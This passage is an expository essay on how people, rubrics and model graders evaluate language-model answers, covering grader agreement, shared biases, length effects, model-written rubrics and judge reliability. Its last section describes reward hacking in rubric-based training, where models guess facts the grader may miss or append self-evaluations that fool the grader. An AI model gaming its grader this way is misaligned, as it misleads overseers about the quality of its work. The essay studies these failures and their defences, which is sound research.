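Expert grading has since been done on a much larger scale. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI evaluation of economically valuable work, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. A typical task would take a professional about seven hours. Graders from the same occupation saw the request and ranked unlabelled work by models and one human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

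Each model produced three pieces of work for each of 220 tasks, and three graders judged each piece, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison, grading one model would take about a working year, and grading all seven models tested would take about seven. The total may be lower, since a grader could rank several pieces of work in one sitting.

The graders agreed 71% of the time, counting cases where one chose a tie and the other a preference as half an agreement. WebGPT's labellers, who spent a sixth as much time, had a slightly higher agreement rate.

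| Graders | Hours per 1,000 judgements | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors with cited sources (Nakano and colleagues) | 167 | 73% | at most 0.46 |
| Subject experts (Xu and colleagues) | 250–500 | – | 0.40–0.65 |
| Professionals in the occupation (Patwardhan and colleagues) | over 1,000 | 71% | at most 0.42 |

The table suggests that more time and knowledge won't remove most of the disagreement. GDPval's requests were also precisely specified, unlike "Describe Lisbon". But the tasks differ too much for the table to show that expertise is useless. A spreadsheet or a legal brief has more ways to be good or bad than a paragraph about swear words, and non-experts grading GDPval might have agreed with each other for the wrong reasons, such as a shared liking for neat slides.

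Graders probably disagree partly because they are asked for one overall verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues say that graders weighed style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the models and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Graders who gave more weight to calculations than to slides could have put GPT-5 ahead, even if they judged the accuracy and layout of each piece of work the same way.

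Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's. The best models are now well ahead of all seven, so grading would probably be harder today. Human graders agree most when two answers differ greatly in quality, but developers need human grading least in those cases.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 conversations about health, and that physicians wrote the rubrics for scoring the answers. Once experts have written a rubric, graders can apply it to every new model, whereas a GDPval-style comparison needs an expert again for each new piece of work. This difference matters because finding rare failures takes a very large number of graded answers. For example, the survey reports that models' performance on HealthBench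 drops by a third in the worst case, with emergencies among the weak spots.

### The arithmetic of repeated grading

The obvious remedy for an unreliable grader is to average the scores of several. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had members of their lab score 54 pieces of work on each of three tasks, with three people scoring each piece. The raters used a written rubric and did not know which model had helped to make the work. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.30, which is a realistic starting point for averaging.

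That correlation is also the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in one person's scores that reflects something other raters see too. With a reliability of 0.3, every 10 units of variation contain 3 that raters share and 7 that belong to one rater. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the rest by $k$. With five raters, the 7 units shrink to 1.4, so the reliability of the average is 3 / (3 + 1.4) = 0.68. In general, if one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ graders has

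$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the consent form calculation in the section on clarity used in reverse. The table applies it to 1,000 comparisons at 10 minutes each.

| Graders per comparison | Reliability of the average | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 167 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 333 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 833 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1,667 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 3,500 |

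The gain from adding graders shrinks quickly. Going from one grader to five raises reliability by 0.38, but the next five add only 0.13. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 on 1,000 comparisons would take nearly as many hours as WebGPT's labellers spent on more than 21,000. Reaching it for the clarity ratings of the consent forms would take about 60 readers, because one reader's reliability was only 0.13.

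The 833 hours needed to collect five verdicts on each of 1,000 comparisons would also be enough to collect one verdict on each of 5,000. The second option is usually better for finding out which of two models is better overall, because it averages over more prompts as well as more graders. Schulman made a similar point about training, where a large noisy set of comparisons can be as good as a smaller clean one. Repeated grading is worthwhile when the verdict on a particular answer matters, when new prompts are expensive to write, or when the aim is to measure how much people disagree.

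### Errors that graders share

The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent, so it counts an error they all make as reliability. Schulman worried less about noise than about consistent biases like this, such as people's frequent preference for longer answers. Models trained on their verdicts then become wordy, unless labellers have instructions to reward brevity.

Suppose that of the 3 shared units of variation, 2 reflect real quality and 1 reflects a preference for longer answers, unrelated to quality. The average of five graders' scores still has a reliability of 0.68, but only 2 / 4.4 = 45% of its variation reflects quality. With a hundred graders, the reliability would rise to 0.98 and the share that reflects quality to 65%. No number of graders can raise that share above two thirds, and the shared preference for length can't be detected from the agreement figures.

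Hosking and colleagues' experiment with assertive wording suggests that some such errors are large. If nearly every labeller misses a false claim because it sounds confident, five labellers will usually all miss it, and their agreement will make the wrong verdict seem reliable.

Expectations can also bias graders. Morabito and colleagues gave 162 participants one of six models to use on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Each participant first read a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Before using the model, those who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The study also had people score the finished work. Its quality depended on which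 model participants actually used, and the description made no significant difference.

How well people did on the tasks also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations predicted it fairly well. Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data from users may measure expectations at least as much as ability. That is probably too strong for the grading discussed here, because their participants rated a model after working with it, whereas a labeller rates a text. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the human raters' average, so the study could easily have missed a real link between performance and opinion. The result is still a good reason to hide a model's name from graders.

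Graders may recognise a model even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from GDPval's files but left the style and content unchanged. They warn that graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its frequent use of the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If graders who recognise a famous model all favour it, they will agree more often but judge less accurately.

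### Mistakes and differences of taste

The calculations so far treat all disagreement between graders as noise, but some of it may reflect real differences in taste. One reader wants the plain facts about Lisbon, and another wants to know what it feels like to walk through Alfama at dusk. They can rank two descriptions of the city in opposite orders without either being wrong.

Morabito and colleagues' raters agreed less as the tasks became more open. The correlation between their scores was 0.39 for the images, which had a target to match, 0.28 for the messages, which had a written brief, and 0.23 for the acronyms, which only had to be funny. With 54 pieces of work per task, the differences could be partly due to chance, but the order is consistent with taste mattering more when the prompt specifies less.

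The best data on how people divide come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended prompts and collected 25 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each of 15 answers per prompt. They also collected 25 verdicts on each of 10 pairs of answers per prompt. That makes 31,250 judgements from 2,296 people, who earned an average of $15 an hour. (At that rate, the 833 hours in the table above would cost about $12,500.)

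With 25 judgements of the same thing, researchers can look at how opinion divides as well as at the average. Jiang and colleagues measured the division by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$. If everyone chooses the same option, $H$ is 0. If people spread evenly over all five, it is 2.32. For pairs of answers, the results were skewed towards the high end, and on some pairs every option, from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, had similar support. Average ratings were often similar even for answers that divided people.

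However, a high entropy doesn't show that people have strong and opposite tastes, because someone who barely sees a difference between two answers may pick one more or less at random. The instructions told people to follow their intuition when unsure. Random picks are more likely if the answers are very alike, and the paper's best-known claim is that different models give strikingly similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) disputes the evidence for that claim, partly because the original study collected no human-written answers for comparison, but it leaves open whether the effect is real.

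Some disagreement also comes from grader error, even on creative prompts. One of the paper's sample prompts is to write a two-sentence advertisement for a car-cleaning service, with at most 30 characters per sentence. Both sample answers include a sentence that is over the limit. A grader who picks the livelier one may have decided that the limit matters little, or may not have counted the characters.

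Researchers can separate taste from noise by asking the same people to score the answers again after they have forgotten their first scores. Suppose that of the 10 units of variation in the earlier example, 3 are shared, 4 are lasting personal taste and 3 are passing noise. Two different people's scores would correlate at 0.3, but one person's scores on two occasions would correlate at 0.7, because that person's taste would affect both. If the 7 unshared units were all noise, both correlations would be 0.3. The most detailed data on disagreement about open-ended answers come from 25 people judging each answer once, so they show how much people disagree but can't separate taste from noise.

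What a developer should do with a split vote depends on whether it comes from noise or from lasting differences in taste. Averaging reduces noise, but averaging over lasting tastes gives the preference of the larger group, or a compromise that suits neither. If 13 of 25 people want plain facts about Lisbon and 12 want atmosphere, a reward model trained on the majority verdict will score plain facts higher, and the other 12 people will get a description they like less. WebGPT merged "much better" with "better", which makes this worse because 13 people with a slight preference then outvote 12 with a strong one.

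Standard methods for cleaning up crowdsourced data can also penalize workers for uncommon taste as if they were careless. Many of these methods estimate each worker's reliability from how well their answers match everyone else's, and give less weight to workers whose answers don't match. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing*, point out that most quality-control methods assume each task has a single true answer. That assumption holds for the year of the earthquake, so a labeller who keeps accepting 1775 deserves less weight. But the choice between facts and atmosphere has no single true answer, and the same method would gradually reduce the weight of people just because their taste is uncommon.

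A developer can avoid some of this by asking for separate judgments on accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding, as Xu and colleagues recommend. Labellers can then check the source when they disagree about the year, and accept that they can both be right when they disagree about atmosphere. But each extra judgment takes time, and WebGPT's labellers were already spending 10 minutes on each comparison.

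## Combining the scores and handing the grading to models

A developer who has separate scores for accuracy, clarity and the handling of opinion still needs a way to decide which answer is better overall. Suppose graders score two descriptions of Lisbon from 0 to 1 on each quality.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Separating opinion from fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

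The usual method is a weighted average. With equal weights, A wins by 0.77 to 0.73. If clarity gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, B wins by 0.80 to 0.66. A much smaller change would also reverse the result. If clarity has weight $w$ and the other two qualities split the rest equally, A scores $0.9 - 0.4w$ and B scores $0.65 + 0.25w$, so B wins once $w$ passes about 0.38. With equal weights, $w$ is about 0.33, and it would be hard to argue that one of these values is right and the other wrong.

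Averaging is also a choice, and it lets clear prose make up for wrong dates. A developer who scores each answer by its worst quality would pick B, whose lowest score is 0.6 to A's 0.5. One who first rejects every answer with an accuracy below 0.8 would pick A.

A score's stated weight can also differ a lot from its actual effect on the ranking. Suppose accuracy scores run from 0.85 to 0.95 across a large set of answers, and clarity scores from 0.3 to 0.9. If the three scores have equal weights, clarity can move an answer's average by 0.2 and accuracy by only 0.03, so the ranking depends mostly on clarity.

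In a pairwise comparison, each grader weighs the criteria privately, and nobody records the weights. If six of ten graders give clarity a weight above 0.38, B wins six votes to four, even if all ten agree on every number in the table.

### What people say they weigh

Researchers could estimate these hidden weights if people rated every answer on each quality and also gave an overall verdict. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected something close to this in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how important various qualities are in a language model's answers. Most of them then talked with some of 21 models. They rated up to four answers to their opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After the conversation, they said how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite. The table gives typical importance ratings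 out of 100.

| Quality | In the survey | For the actual choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 97 | 84 |
| Fluency | 92 | 87 |
| Reflecting the person's values | 53 | 72 |

In the survey, people gave factuality more importance than fluency, but fluency came slightly ahead when they explained their choices. The importance individuals gave factuality in the survey also correlated only weakly (0.15) with the importance they gave it after their conversations. People may not know how much each quality matters to them, or the topics may have changed their priorities, since Kirk and colleagues encouraged conversations about values and controversies, where there is often less to check.

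The real weights can't be estimated from these data because people rated the separate qualities only for their favourite answer, so nobody can tell whether the answers they rejected were less accurate or just less fluent. The reasons are also self-reported. Someone who wrongly believes the Lisbon earthquake happened in 1775 could sincerely say they chose an answer with that date for its accuracy.

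The choices show that people's preferences differ widely. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the times it was shown.

### Length and style

Kirk and colleagues also tested which surface features went with higher overall ratings. Longer answers, numbered points and a closing question such as "Would you like to know more?" did. Line breaks, phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" and refusals went with lower ratings, and the link was stronger for refusals than for the disclaimers. Training a model on these ratings could therefore discourage it from disclaiming opinions, though it wouldn't necessarily lead it to state them as fact. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. Length might have mattered more if the researchers hadn't told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from swaying people.

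Model graders seem to favor long answers even more than people do. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 2,079 answers. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, both people and models gave longer answers higher scores, but the models' scores rose more steeply with length, and the models rarely gave a long answer a low score. Scores based on word overlap with a reference answer instead fell as answers got longer.

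A cap on length, like the one in PRISM, removes most of the problem but changes the task. Another approach is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. This adds a term to the formula that reward models commonly use:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \beta(L_A - L_B))}}$$

Here $L$ is an answer's length in hundreds of words and $\beta$ is the effect of each extra hundred words. Suppose one model's answers are 200 words longer than another's and win 65% of comparisons. The exponent must then total 0.62. If $\beta$ is 0.25, length accounts for 0.5 of that, and the first model would win only 53% of comparisons if the answers were equally long. The same method works for headings, lists and bold type.

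But some answers are longer because they contain more information. A description of Lisbon that gives the population for both boundaries needs extra words, and the correction would remove some of the credit they earned. One way to estimate $\beta$ more fairly would be to pad answers with sentences that add no information and measure how much their scores rise.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric makes the weights explicit. Someone first writes the criteria, either by hand, as the physicians did for HealthBench, or with a model. A grader then decides whether the answer meets each one. In Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a program checks mechanical criteria such as a word limit, and a model grader reads the prompt and the answer to judge the rest. Each criterion gets a yes or a no, and the score is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

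$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Rubrics in RubricHub average more than 30 criteria for writing and medical prompts, but five are enough to show the method. The last column below scores an answer that consists only of "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal."

| Criterion | Points | Lisbon answer | One sentence |
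| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a population and says which boundary it refers to | 2 | No | No |
| Contains no wrong dates | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says whose opinion each judgement of value or taste is | 2 | No | Yes |
| Makes sense to an adult who has never been to Portugal | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **10** | **3** | **8** |

The single sentence wins easily because it has no dates to get wrong and no opinions to attribute. Changing the third criterion to "Gives the correct year of at least one historical event" lowers the single sentence's score to 5, but this answer then gets full marks: "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. About half a million people live within the municipal boundary. An earthquake destroyed most of the city in 1755." It omits the river, the hills and what the city is like today.

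Adding "It lies on the Mediterranean" would not lower this answer's score because no criterion covers geography, even though Lisbon is on the Atlantic side of Portugal. A wrong second historical date would not lower the score either. A criterion such as "Contains no false claims" would catch both errors, but the grader would then have to check every claim, which is the laborious work that a short rubric avoids. The fourth criterion has a different weakness, because an answer that has already stated one opinion as fact loses no further points for adding ten more.

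*RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same problem in rubrics that models write. If a rubric omits an essential criterion or states it too loosely, a poor answer can earn full marks, and training then reinforces that answer.

### Criteria written by models

Few developers can pay experts to write a rubric for every prompt, so they often have a model write it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much less accurate this makes the grading. It used 1,147 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were already known. Annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Several models then chose the better answer in each pair, first with no rubric, then with a rubric they had written themselves, and finally with the human one. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the human preference.

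| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Despite their scores in the first column, these models could still be useful for grading ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. A grader that favors these features will score below 50%, so even an irrelevant rubric might help by making it rely on them less. That could explain some of the gain in the second column, but not the rise to over 80% in the third.

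The models' rubrics often missed requirements that the prompt didn't state. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the answer to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed a rate of 3% and penalised one that asked for the rate. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced didn't match any human criterion. Sampling more rubrics didn't help. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that model-written rubrics lacked the fine detail of human ones, though they came closer when the model was first given rubrics for similar prompts.

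A rubric can make a grader worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with one it had written from the prompt alone. Its accuracy rose to 66.8% when it saw sample answers before writing the rubric. Criteria such as "is clear and complete" may fit both answers equally well, while sample answers show where good and bad ones differ.

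Shen and colleagues therefore break up any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, and repeat this until the model stops finding useful new ones. They also discard criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. This is an easy way to remove criteria that reward worse answers, but it could also remove a good criterion that exposes a mistake the stronger model makes.

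Another problem is overlap. If a rubric asks whether an answer is clear, easy to follow and well explained, it may count one quality three times. Shen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most $e^{-\Xi/2}$, where $\Xi$ measures how much the criteria reveal about which answer is better. Suppose there are $m$ equally weighted criteria, each with the same average power $\mu$ to pick out the better answer and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$, then

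$$\Xi = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} \times \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Ten criteria are worth ten times as much as one when $\rho = 0$, but only 1.8 times as much when $\rho = 0.5$. At $\rho = 0.5$, no number of criteria can be worth more than twice as much as one. Adding criteria that share errors therefore has the same limit as adding graders who share errors. Giving correlated criteria less weight raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3%.

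The gap between model and human rubrics may not last. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model what separated the better answer from the worse one in thousands of human comparisons, instead of asking what makes a good answer. They used the results to build a bank of criteria, with learned weights and a method for choosing which criteria suit a new prompt. On RubricBench, their method scored 82.8%, almost the same as human rubrics (83.1%) and far above rubrics the same grader generated itself (59.0%).

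Some of this gain may be specific to the test. The comparisons came from a dataset that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the criteria may still reflect the habits of that dataset's labellers. Criteria learned from people's choices also reproduce any hidden weights behind those choices. That helps in predicting preferences, but not in catching wrong dates if the labellers cared too little about them.

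### How model graders apply a rubric

Even with human-written rubrics, the best graders in RubricBench disagreed with the human preference about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of this to real ambiguity and some to mistakes in applying the rubric. In two cases, the grader replaced the rubric's explicit weights with its own. One rubric required a complete piece of replacement code, and the grader noted that one answer lacked this but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In the other case, neither answer met the essential requirement of naming a real NFL quarterback, and the grader picked the one that met more of the other criteria.

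Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, raise a more basic doubt about whether graders respond to the answer at all. They trained a small program to predict a model grader's yes/no verdicts on medical answers from the text of the criterion alone, without the answer or the conversation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on yes verdicts and on no verdicts, was between 80% and 88%. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%.

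The grader isn't necessarily at fault, because almost every description of Lisbon says that it is in Portugal and very few give a population for both boundaries. Anyone could predict many correct verdicts from those two criteria alone. Bagaria and colleagues recognise that differences in how hard the criteria are to meet could explain the result, and they ran two further tests.

- They had a model write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The grader's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It stayed the same in 44.4% and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%.
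- They kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

These are very poor results, but a small model wrote the answers and reversed criteria, which could contain mistakes even though the researchers inspected them. An answer can also fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer with no date fails whether the criterion asks for the year 1755 or 1775. Bagaria and colleagues say that limited model capacity isn't the problem, but this seems premature because they tested only one grader, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters. Running the same tests on a current model would be inexpensive, and any developer who relies on a model grader could do it with their own rubric.

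### Agreement with people on long answers

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 7,323 pairs of long answers to questions in 15 subjects, in English and Chinese. Each question had a reference answer that experts had checked. The two answers in a pair were usually close in quality, and graders could call a tie.

| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
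| People with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Answer length alone | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, had the best average of the automatic methods, but it was still 19 points behind people. In Chinese, GPT-4o did barely better than a rule that looked only at length. Models were especially bad at recognising ties. When people called a pair a tie, the best model agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. If 15% of pairs were ties, a grader that always picked a winner could never score above 85%, however well it judged the rest.

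Xian and colleagues report much better agreement. On the Yahoo! Answers questions, scores from a GPT-4 grader with detailed instructions had correlations of 0.55 to 0.84 with human ratings, depending on which model had written the answers. These questions were open-ended, so model graders can work without an answer key. On factual questions based on Wikipedia, the same method had an average correlation of 0.49, slightly worse than simple word overlap with a reference answer (0.56).

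Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from what they measured. A correlation over a wide range of answers partly reflects how well a grader tells terrible answers from good ones, and Fan and colleagues removed most of those easy cases. If people's scores and a model's scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8, the two will agree on which answer is better in about 80% of randomly chosen pairs. But when people's scores for two answers differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the model will agree with people only 59% of the time. The same grader could therefore show high agreement in one study and do little better than chance in another.

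A model grader may therefore be good enough to find the worst descriptions of Lisbon in a large batch but unreliable for choosing between two good ones. As models improve, more comparisons are between two good answers. The graders are also improving, and those in both studies are well behind current models, so the exact percentages are out of date. Graders will still be less reliable when the two answers are close in quality.

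Xian and colleagues found two other reasons for caution. The first is self-preference, a grader's tendency to favor its own answers. Gemini 2.0 beat Claude 3.5 in 39% of comparisons when Gemini was the grader, 16% when GPT-4o was, and 6% when Claude was. The three graders still put the three models in the same order, so rankings may be safer than win rates. The second reason is randomness in the grader's output. Changing only the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, moved GPT-4o from fourth place to sixth or second on one set of questions, because most of the models' scores were close together.

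### Training on the score

A rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B, an open model, first on answers that had scored well and then with this method. It scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 46.7 for the developer's trained version of the same model and 67.2 for GPT-5.

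HealthBench also uses rubrics, so some of that gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics in general. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, the lead over the developer's version was smaller (58.5 to 51.1). The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the GPQA Diamond result suggests that the training did more than teach the model to satisfy a grader.

Developers also use this method for writing with no correct answer. In *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model judge compares each text with a good reference, using a rubric that another model wrote. Training also rewards useful revisions in the writing model's reasoning, but only if the final text at least ties with the reference. Without that condition, the model could earn points for revisions that look careful but lead to a bad text.

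*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what can go wrong by dividing a grader's score $J$ into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is real quality, $B$ is everything the grader wrongly rewards, such as length or flattery, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$.

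This helps explain why training can work well at first and then go wrong. Suppose a model's descriptions of Lisbon vary independently in $r_{\text{true}}$ and $B$, with variances of 2 and 1. Favouring high scores will then raise real quality about twice as fast as bias. Once the model is using nearly everything it knows about Lisbon, the variance in real quality may fall to, say, 0.2, while the variance in $B$ stays at 1 because the model can still add words and confidence. Five sixths of any further gain in the score would then come from $B$. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which two scores rise together and then diverge as the model learns to satisfy the grader used in training without writing better answers.

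Errors that graders miss have the same effect. Suppose a rubric gives one point for the year of the earthquake, and the model has a 30% chance of guessing it correctly. The honest answer, "in the eighteenth century", earns nothing. If the grader notices half of all wrong years, a guess earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 points on average, so training favours guessing. Taking off a point for each wrong year the grader notices lowers this average to 0.30, which is still more than the honest answer earns. With this penalty, guessing scores worse than the honest answer only if the grader catches more than about 71% of wrong years. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, so with graders like them even a heavy penalty might not be enough to discourage guessing.

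A model's answer can also include text that influences the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier researchers saw models add long self-evaluations that fooled the grader. For example, a description of Lisbon might end with "All dates above have been checked and all opinions attributed." Those researchers proposed adding criteria that penalise such tricks, but this only works for tricks that someone has already noticed.

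As a more general defence, *Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria works best. A variant drops similar criteria together, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion would keep rewarding the same trick. Dropout makes it harder for a model to exploit any one criterion, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. With the repaired Lisbon rubric, a model could still say the city is on the Mediterranean at every training step without losing a point.
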